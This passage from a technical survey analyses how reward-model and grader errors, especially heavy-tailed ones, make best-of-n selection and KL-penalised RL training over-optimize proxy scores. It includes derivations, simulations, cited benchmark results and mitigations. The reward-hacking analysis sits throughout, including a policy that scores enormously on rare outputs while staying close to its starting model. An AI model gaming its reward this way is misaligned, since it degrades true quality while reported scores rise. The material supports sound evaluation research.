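| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 16.5 |

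Over the whole range, four of these models put fewer than half of the pairs in the right order, which is worse than guessing. Their high scores were misleading because they couldn't judge these programs at all. Eurus is the only one of the 13 with a clear rise followed by a fall, and its result depends on how we define the top. If we take the top eight programs instead of the top four, they are 0.3 points better than average. The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B could also be due to chance, given how many combinations Gui and colleagues tested.

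The wrong programs with high scores were mostly well presented. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer, with three more lines. They were 13 percentage points more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, 3 points more likely to have a description inside the function, and about 2 points more likely to be valid Python and to define the function the prompt asked for. However, they were 13 points less likely to include examples or tests. Gui and colleagues warn that these are only associations. Most of the differences are small, and nobody varied one feature at a time to see whether the score changed.

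Length alone is a bad guide to quality. The collection also includes a deliberately crude scorer that rewards long answers, and the eighth of answers it scored highest were worse than average on all five tasks. The audit can therefore detect poor answers at the top of a scorer's range on tasks other than programming.

The results depended on which AI model had written the programs. The four programs that Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama-3-8B had written them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. The other five reward models also did well on some models' programs and badly on others'. A developer who tests a reward model on one AI model's programs therefore can't assume the result holds for another's.

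### How common bad upper tails are

Yano and colleagues found the warning sign, a wider spread among wrong answers, in most cases. Gui and colleagues found few cases in which the high-scoring answers were worse than average. The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the score range. In the example with means of 2 and 0, the top eighth of answers is 71% correct, compared with 50% overall, so the reward model would easily pass the audit. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones only at much higher scores, and about one answer in 1,450 scores above 6. Gui and colleagues couldn't have seen this with 32 answers per prompt.

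A developer who picks the best of a few dozen answers therefore runs less risk than one who picks from thousands. The audit gives the better evidence about ordinary use, but its 13 reward models and the four chatbots that wrote the answers all date from 2024 or earlier. Yano and colleagues used newer reward models, including four from the Skywork V2 series of 2025, but the answers they describe in detail came from Llama-3-8B and the older Pythia-12B.

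Gui and colleagues also tested three small Skywork V2 models and the older Tulu-3 on 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics problems. When the models saw the question and answer in the normal format, none of the eight combinations of model and problem set showed a clear decline at the top of the scores. For Tulu-3 on competition problems, the top 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When the researchers submitted the answer alone, as if a user had written it, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. The changed format seems to have caused most of the drop, because the top 1% were still correct 4.9 points more often than average when a placeholder replaced the question in the normal format.

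These newer tests leave out programming, where the failures occurred. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) fill part of the gap in *Themis*, using about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. They tested more than 50 reward models and found limited ability to judge anything beyond whether a program works, such as its speed, security or readability. But they measured accuracy over all pairs, which can't show whether the highest-scored programs are good. Developers who use a current reward model to choose programs should check the highest-scored ones by running them, and repeat this for each model that writes the programs.

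## What happens when the highest-scored output is selected

With best-of-n selection, a grader's error matters only if it changes which output wins. As a developer generates more outputs per prompt, the winner comes from a smaller fraction at the top of the score distribution, so errors there matter more relative to errors elsewhere.

### How selection weights the score range

Give every output a model might produce for a prompt a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of outputs that score lower. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at rank $u$. If a developer draws $N$ outputs, one at rank $u$ wins when the other $N-1$ all rank below it, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ outputs could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and its average true quality is

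$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

When the highest-scored of $N$ outputs is selected, the probability that its score is in the top 1% of the score distribution is $1-0.99^N$. This is 4% for 4 outputs, 15% for 16 and 47% for 64. With 64 outputs, the probability that its score is in the bottom 90% is only 0.1%.

Gui and colleagues, who audited 13 reward models, also work out what one more output adds:

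$$V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

A new output changes the result only if it beats the current winner, in which case it adds the difference in $Q$ between their two ranks. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is largest at $u=N/(N+1)$, so the value of a fourth output depends mostly on whether $Q$ rises or falls near the 75th percentile of scores, and the value of a hundredth output depends mostly on whether it rises or falls near the 99th. If $Q$ never falls, extra outputs never lower $V$. If $Q$ rises to a peak and then falls, $V$ may rise and then fall, rise throughout, or fall throughout.

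For example, the reward model Tulu-3 scored answers to competition problems without seeing the questions. Its top-scored answer was correct most often when it chose among three or four answers per problem, and 6.0 percentage points less often when it chose among 256. If three is the best number, $Q$ turns near the 75th percentile, far below the top.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that the winner's average quality can have at most one turning point as the number of outputs grows. This is true if $Q$ has at most one turning point, but not in general. Suppose outputs in the lowest 90% of scores have an average quality of 0.5, the next 9% are perfect (quality 1), the next 0.99% are worthless (quality 0), and the top 0.01% are perfect. The winner's average quality is then 0.54 with one output, 0.73 with 10, 0.10 with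 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000.

The ranks in these formulas compare outputs for the same prompt, and a grader's overall correlation can hide how poorly it ranks them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. If scores and quality were jointly normal, the expected share would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27%.

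The judge gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

A low average error doesn't rule out large errors among the highest-scored outputs either. Suppose a reward model's squared error averages 0.01 over all outputs, which is a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all of that error falls on the 1% of outputs with the highest scores, the typical error among them is 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a better selection method can't fully solve this. If a developer wants outputs as good as a chosen 1% of what the model produces, every selection method falls short by at least 0.25 in some case with this average error.

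### Three graders with the same average error

A small example shows which errors do the damage. Suppose 60% of outputs are poor, with a true quality of 0, 30% are middling (0.5) and 10% are excellent (1). A random output has an average quality of 0.25. Three graders give scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, and each makes one kind of mistake:

- The first gives the top score to 5% of the poor outputs.
- The second gives the top score to 20% of the middling outputs.
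- The third gives a middling score to 60% of the excellent outputs.

All three graders have a mean absolute error of 0.03. The first, for example, is wrong by 1 on 5% of 60% of the outputs, which is 3% of the total. It gives the top score to those 3% by mistake and to the 10% that are excellent, so if one output is picked at random from those with the top score, its average quality is 10/13, or 0.77. The average is 0.81 for the second grader and 1 for the third, which gives the top score only to excellent outputs.

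A small set of outputs may not include one with the top score. The last three columns of the table account for this, assuming ties are broken at random.

| Grader's mistake | Random pick from the top score | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Poor outputs scored as excellent | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Middling outputs scored as excellent | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
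| Excellent outputs scored as middling | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The third grader misses most of the excellent outputs. With 4 or 16 outputs, which may include only one excellent output or none, it therefore does slightly worse than the second grader. With 64 outputs, it will probably recognize at least one excellent output, and one is enough. The other two graders gain almost nothing from going beyond 16 outputs, because false top scores increase at the same rate as deserved ones.

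### How the error distribution decides the outcome

On a continuous scale, outputs don't tie for the top score, and the top score keeps rising as the set grows. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on quality. A very high score could then come from a good output with a large error or from a worse output with an even larger one. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

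The table below shows this for a prompt on which half of the outputs are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). It compares three error distributions, each with a scale of 1. With Laplace errors, each extra unit of error lowers the probability by the same factor, while with normal errors that factor keeps growing. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, so extreme errors stay relatively common.

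| Score | Good outputs, normal errors | Good outputs, Laplace errors | Good outputs, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

An output that scores 10 has an error of 9 if it is good and 10 if it is bad. With normal errors, an error of 9 is thousands of times more likely than one of 10, so the output is almost certainly good. With the heavy-tailed errors, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times more likely, so the score is only weak evidence of quality.

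Gui and colleagues prove how the average true quality of the highest-scored output changes as the number of outputs grows, assuming true quality has a fixed minimum and maximum. If the grader's errors are normally distributed, this average rises to the maximum. With Laplace errors, it levels off above the average for a random output. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average for a random output, so if selection helps at all, some finite number of outputs is best.

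The best number of outputs to choose from can be small. In the half-good, half-bad example, it is 5 when the errors follow a t distribution with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3 degrees, and 22 to 24 with 5. The size of the errors hardly changes this number, though it changes how much selection helps. With normal errors, more outputs always help, but slowly, because the largest of $N$ errors grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

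A high correlation between score and quality delays the decline in true quality but doesn't prevent it. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with very heavy tails (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best number of outputs to choose from from 12 to 32. Using 512 outputs rather than the best number lowered true quality by 0.50 standard deviations at the lower correlation and by 0.30 at the higher one.

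Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors among normal ones has the same effect when selecting from enough outputs. If a grader is badly wrong about only the top 0.01% of scores, those errors can change the average result of best-of-64 selection by at most 0.6% of the quality scale. With 100,000 outputs, they determine almost the whole result. A test on 64 outputs per prompt therefore gives no assurance about selection from thousands.

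*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar contrast when quality has no maximum and someone accepts any output that scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted outputs grows without limit if the errors are independent of quality and their tails are light enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed and extreme quality is much rarer than extreme errors, average quality falls back to that of a random output. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

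Other work on Goodhart's law uses correlation, which can mislead here. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* finds that with normal errors the correlation between the measure and the goal drops slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter, while with power-law errors it can become negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law (2025)* calls the normal case benign, because the average value of the goal keeps rising even as the correlation disappears. This is another case of range restriction, in which the scores no longer rank the selected outputs well even though those outputs are still much better than the ones left out.

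Gui and colleagues and Kwa and colleagues prove guarantees for light-tailed errors, assuming that the errors are independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops this assumption. Its benign result requires only that quality and errors follow a joint normal distribution. It also gives a case where heavy-tailed errors depend on quality and somewhat lighter tails make the outcome worse. Kwa and colleagues found that a reward model's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, but they think that errors and quality are probably related in practice.

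### When errors vary more at some levels of quality

The simplest form of dependence is for the errors to have a larger spread at some levels of quality than at others. Suppose the errors are normal with mean zero, so that the grader has no bias anywhere, but have a standard deviation $\sigma(r)$ that depends on the true quality $r$. The logarithm of the probability density of a score $s$ is then, apart from terms that don't involve $s$,

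$$-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(r)^2}+\frac{s\,r}{\sigma(r)^2}$$

The first term grows with $s^2$ and the second only with $s$, so the first term dominates at very high scores. The first term depends on quality only through the spread. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that if the spread is largest at a single level of quality, the quality of the highest-scored output approaches that level as the number of outputs grows.

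This example uses the same mix of 60% poor, 30% middling and 10% excellent outputs. It assumes the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for poor and excellent outputs and 0.4 for middling ones.

| Score above | Share of all outputs | Middling outputs among these | Excellent outputs among these | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.2% | 39% | 61% | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 2.8% | 43% | 57% | 0.78 |
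| 1.5 | 0.25% | 75% | 25% | 0.62 |
| 2.0 | 0.003% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |

At every threshold, the selected outputs are better on average than random outputs, which have an average quality of 0.25. But outputs in the top 8% of scores are much better on average than those in the top 0.003%.

If the spread is largest for the worst outputs, picking the highest-scored of many outputs can do worse than picking one at random. Gui and colleagues simulated this with up to 512 outputs, at six levels of correlation between score and quality. In four of the six cases, quality peaked at 4 to 32 outputs and then clearly declined. In the case with the largest decline, the selected output ended up worse on average than a random one. Quality declined in one of the four cases even though the scores put 83% of pairs in the right order. When the spread was largest for the best outputs instead, quality was highest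 at 512 outputs in all six cases.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which every excellent output gets the correct score. True quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for outputs within one standard deviation of the mean contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are correct. The averages below are calculated from these assumptions.

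| Score above | Average quality with these errors | Average quality without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 4.23 |

The average approaches 1 in the limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which would make extreme selection no better than choosing at random. Among the outputs with errors, the better ones need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score, and at scores far above 4 this advantage slowly brings the average back up to the top of the band. The limit therefore depends on the band's width. If only outputs within 0.1 standard deviations of the average have errors, the limit is 0.1, and nearly all the benefit of extreme selection is gone.

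A grader that is accurate about excellent outputs may still fail to select them. In the example, the grader makes no errors about excellent outputs, but extreme selection still returns mediocre ones. Large errors on excellent outputs can also be harmless. If errors are normally distributed and vary most for the best outputs, selecting the highest-scored output from a large enough set returns one of the best. The result depends on the errors among the outputs with the highest assigned scores, and these outputs can have any true quality.

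### When wrong answers overtake correct ones

For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues treat best-of-n selection as a comparison between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one. In most cases they measured, wrong answers' scores varied more than correct answers' scores.

The effect of selecting the highest-scored answer depends on how many answers there are to choose from. Choosing between two answers instead of taking one helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With very many answers, the top score comes from whichever group, correct or wrong, has the heavier upper tail of scores. For normal distributions, that is the group with the larger standard deviation. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, selection helps at first and then does harm as the number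 of answers grows. If both are reversed, it does harm at first and helps later.

Let the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The largest of $n$ normal values lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

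Solving for $n$ gives the crossover:

$$\ln n^*=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the crossover is $n^*=e^{1/0.18}$, or about 259. It is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.4 gives about 23, and a difference of 0.2 gives about 268,000.

Yano and colleagues describe $n^*$ as a rough scale, not the exact best number of answers. The two agreed well in their simulations but can be far apart. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common, and their scores have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3. A numerical calculation puts the best number at about 16 answers, when the winner is correct 71% of the time. At 259 answers, the value of $n^*$ in this example, the winner is correct about 64% of the time, and it takes more than 3,000 answers for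 this to fall to 50%. Quality starts to decline long before the crossover because a new answer must outscore the current winner to replace it, and high-scoring new answers are increasingly likely to be wrong.

### Limiting the number of outputs

The most direct remedy is to generate fewer outputs. Gui and colleagues tested a cap on the number of answers across their 65 combinations of task and reward model, each with 32 answers per prompt. They used half of the prompts to check whether answers with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than average. If so, they chose the number of answers that worked best on those prompts and measured the result on the other half. Otherwise they kept all 32.

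The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always using 32 answers. Nearly all of that came from the six combinations with a bad upper tail of scores, where the gain was 9.2 points. For four of those six, the best number of answers was one, which means not using the reward model at all.

Choosing a cap on the number of outputs requires reference scores for a sample of outputs, and chance differences in the sample can make a useless reward model look helpful. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment (2026)* proposes a cautious rule that picks the number of outputs whose improvement over a single output has the highest lower confidence bound, or one output if the data don't support any improvement.

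Yano and colleagues instead decide when to stop for each question, without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two normal distributions to the scores so far and assume that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. After at least 32 answers, they stop if the other distribution has the larger spread and the estimated crossover has passed. The table shows the results for four reward models with a planned total of 8,192 answers. "Declining problems" are those on which more answers eventually made selection worse.

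| Reward model | All problems: no stopping | All problems: early stopping | Declining problems: no stopping | Declining problems: early stopping | Declining problems: best of 32 | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-RB2 (Llama 8B) | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 1.7B) | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 15.8% | 28% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 4B) | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 25.2% | 21% |
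| Skywork V2 (Qwen 8B) | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 15.7% | 28% |

Early stopping used between a fifth and a third fewer answers while barely reducing overall accuracy. On the declining problems, it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost after 32 answers. One likely reason is that the crossover comes later than the best stopping point, as in the example above. A fixed limit of 32 answers would have done better on those problems but worse overall. For RM-RB2, it would have given 31.5% accuracy on all problems, compared with 35.0% for early stopping.

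The method can also stop when it should continue. In 11% of cases, wrong answers had the higher mean score, which violates the method's main assumption. This does harm only if correct answers' scores also have the larger spread, because more answers would then eventually help. Yano and colleagues found both conditions in 1.4% of cases, and in 0.4% when they required the means to differ by at least 1.

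### Choosing less strictly

Another approach keeps all the outputs but doesn't always take the one with the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n selection to an auction, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth. Soft best-of-n reduces this risk by choosing output $i$, with score $r_i$, at random with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

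At $\lambda=0$ every output is equally likely to be selected, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, chooses $\lambda$, or the number of outputs, using a sample whose true quality is known.

Soft selection on raw scores does little to protect against one extreme error. With $\lambda=1$, an output that scores 10 is about 150 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 5. Gui and colleagues therefore replaced the scores with ranks between 0 and 1. With 32 outputs and $\lambda=4$, the top-scoring output is then selected only about 12% of the time, however high its score.

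This version raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points on the six with a bad upper tail, nearly the same as the budget cap. The similarity makes sense because both methods shift weight from the highest scores to lower ranks. A budget cap can leave the other combinations unchanged, but one softness setting for every task would weaken selection where the highest scores are reliable.

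*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)* tested soft selection on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidates at a time. Moderate softness improved results for both types of dynamics error. But no single setting was best on both outcome measures for every type of error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule that doesn't get worse as the number of outputs grows. It penalizes making any output much more likely than it was under the original model. This resembles the KL penalty in training. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-n, while with their rule it rose and leveled off. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

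*Best-of-Tails (2026)* adjusts how strictly it selects for each prompt, based on how the highest scores are distributed. The method needs no reference scores, but the distribution of scores alone can't show whether high scores belong to good outputs. If correct answers have a heavier upper tail than incorrect ones, strict selection is safe however heavy that tail is. Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of the spread of the top scores did not predict where a budget cap would help, although they couldn't test Best-of-Tails itself on their data.

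### Why ranking accuracy gave nearly the same warning

In an audit by Gui and colleagues, a measure of scoring quality at the top of the range predicted selection's failures barely better than accuracy over all pairs, even though selection depends on the top scores. They split each of the 65 combinations into two halves, and a budget cap clearly helped in 9 of the 130 resulting tests. When one of those 9 was paired at random with one of the other tests, the upper-tail measure correctly gave it the higher risk 98.3% of the time, and ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance.

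The formula for best-of-2 explains part of this. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers to a question are correct, and a correct answer outscores a wrong one with probability $A$. Choosing the higher-scored of two answers then changes the chance of a correct answer by

$$V(2)-V(1)=p(1-p)(2A-1)$$

If $A$ is below 50%, even choosing the higher-scored of two answers is worse than taking a single answer. The four reward models for which a single answer was best are the same four that ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so accuracy across the whole score range was enough to identify them.

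Ranking accuracy is not a reliable guide when selecting from much larger numbers of outputs. In the simulation where the grader put 83% of pairs in the right order, the selected output was best when chosen from 32 outputs and got worse when chosen from more. Two graders can also agree on the bottom 99.9% of scores and have almost the same ranking accuracy, yet give opposite results when a developer selects from 10,000 outputs.

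## What happens when a model is trained to raise its score

Training changes the model itself so that a single output is likely to score high, whereas best-of-n selection chooses among the outputs of an unchanged model. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a grader scores them, and each step makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Hundreds of these steps can move a model further towards high scores than choosing among a few dozen outputs would. The model may end up writing text it would almost never have produced before training.

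### The ideal result of training with a KL penalty

Developers often add a KL penalty to limit how far the model moves. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. Training then tries to maximize

$$E_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=E_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

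where $r$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The exact solution, which real training only approximates, multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one output scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta=0.1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta=0.01$. Soft best-of-n applies the same weights to a small set of outputs, with $\lambda=1/\beta$.

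A grader that is equally severe on every output does no harm, because adding a constant to every score multiplies all the factors equally, and the rescaling cancels that. A grader that halves every difference between scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Training then moves the model less, but still towards the right outputs. A grader that keeps the outputs in order but stretches some score differences more than others leaves a best-of-n winner unchanged, but it changes the result of training, because the factors depend on the distances between scores as well as their order.

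Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. This cancels any error that shifts all the scores by the same amount or shrinks the gaps between them by the same factor. But if every output in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a grader that checked only the final outcome gave no training signal in 137 of 150 steps.

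### Reversing the best outputs or promoting the worst

*Chasing the Tail* gives an exact formula for how the location of errors affects the ideal solution. Measure true quality as a rank from 0 to 1 among the starting model's outputs, so that the starting model averages 0.5. Suppose that the grader only reorders the outputs: work of quality $q$ always gets the score $f(q)$, and the scores also spread evenly from 0 to 1. After training, the average quality is

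$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the outputs that score $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight that training gives to that score. Most of the weight goes to high scores. At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of it.

For every $f$, the KL divergence from the starting model is 1.30 at $\beta=0.1$ and 3.61 at $\beta=0.01$. By the standard best-of-n formula, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, these correspond to choosing the best of 9 outputs and the best of 99.

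The paper compares a grader that reverses the order of the best outputs with one that reverses the order of the worst. The first three rows of the table show the formula's results for these cases, with 10% of outputs reversed. The last two rows show its results for errors the paper doesn't consider.

| Grader's error | Average quality, $\beta=0.1$ | Average quality, $\beta=0.01$ | As $\beta$ approaches 0 |
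|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reverses the order of the worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Scores an average 1% above everything else | 0.86 | 0.68 | about 0.5 |
| Scores the worst 1% above everything else | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

*Chasing the Tail* compares the reversals and concludes that over-optimization comes mainly from inaccuracy in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough to guide training well. Reversing the best 10% causes over-optimization. As the penalty weakens, average quality peaks at about 0.925, near $\beta=0.04$, and then falls to 0.90. Reversing the worst 10% changes the average by only about a millionth at $\beta=0.1$.

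But the comparison is uneven because the reversed outputs in the worst 10% only trade places with each other, so no poor output gets a high score. In the last two rows of the table, the grader ranks all the excellent outputs correctly relative to each other but still does far more damage, because it wrongly scores 1% of the outputs above them.

The result that applies depends on which outputs score highest. If poor and average outputs reliably score below excellent ones, only errors among the excellent outputs matter, and even completely reversing their order lowers true quality by no more than the gap between the best and worst outputs in the reversed group. If a few poor or average outputs reach the top, they determine the outcome of strong training. The formula covers both cases, provided that "the high-reward region" means the outputs with the highest assigned scores rather than the highest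 true quality.

The formula also assumes that equally good outputs get equal scores. Real graders give them somewhat different scores, and this variation alone can put average work at the top of the score range, as happened when selection favored mid-quality outputs with large scoring errors.

### Refining rubrics with excellent answers

The rubric experiment in *Chasing the Tail* tested whether a grader that better separates excellent answers also trains a better model. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, which is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, then compared two answers and revised the criteria to tell them apart. In one medical example, two answers gave the same correct diagnosis and tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric, which added a criterion about urgent imaging, gave them 25 and 22 out of 27.

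The two answers came from either a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or a great one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some rubrics went through four rounds of revision, the last of which drew on answers from 16 leading models. During training, GPT-4.1-mini used each rubric to score the outputs of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open-weight model. The win rates show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench is a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians.

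| Pairs used to revise the rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so that disagreement between two different models wouldn't blur the comparison. But this means the win rates measure how closely the trained model matches GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from quality. The rise in HealthBench scores is therefore better evidence that the answers improved.

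The experiment only partly supports the theory. It didn't test four good pairs, so some of the gain from four great pairs may come from the extra rounds of revision. Comparing one good pair with one great pair avoids this problem, and the difference is 4.1 percentage points in health and 3.1 in finance. The rubrics from varied models trained the best model, even though they agreed with GPT-4.1 on high-scoring answers slightly less often than the rubrics from four great pairs did (47.9% versus 49.2%). That difference could be chance, but accuracy on high-scoring answers can't explain the improvement over four great pairs.

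In longer training runs, models trained on the original rubrics or on rubrics revised with one pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on rubrics revised with four varied pairs also declined, but much later.

Adding great answers to the data of an ordinary reward model did not have the same benefit. A reward model trained on the starting model's own answers produced a health win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. Adding the same number of comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score nearly unchanged at 0.303. The paper suggests that the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to an AI judge.

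### The first over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a model's proxy score rises. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's score as the measure of true quality. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels. They then trained a language model to raise a smaller model's score, the proxy, and tracked both scores.

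True quality rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The curves fitted simple formulas in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The gain in the first formula peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The gain in the second formula falls to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

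Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline and raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The size of the trained model mattered less than expected, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, but did not improve the best quality reachable at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result. Later work often leaves the penalty out.

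These curves also rule out independent, normally distributed errors. Such errors would have let true quality keep rising, as they do in best-of-n selection. The errors must therefore have had heavy tails or depended on the kind of output.

### Why a KL penalty can't contain heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score have heavy tails, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score, stay arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence, and still be no better than the starting model. Such a model behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally writes an output with an enormous score.

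A power-law distribution shows how training can raise the average score with little KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the chance that the starting model's output scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so one output in a million scores above 100. If training makes such outputs appear 1% of the time, the average score rises by at least about 1, and the KL divergence is only 0.08. If training instead makes scores above 10,000 appear once in 10,000 outputs, the average rises by at least as much, and the divergence is only 0.002. With a standard normal distribution, the divergence grows as the high scores become rarer and more extreme. It is 5.0 when a tenth of outputs score above 10, and about 50 when a hundredth score above 100.

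The ideal solution doesn't exist for heavy-tailed scores. The factors $e^{r/\beta}$ grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so the probabilities multiplied by these factors have an infinite sum, and no rescaling can make them add up to 1.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would grow together, in which case quality might improve. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

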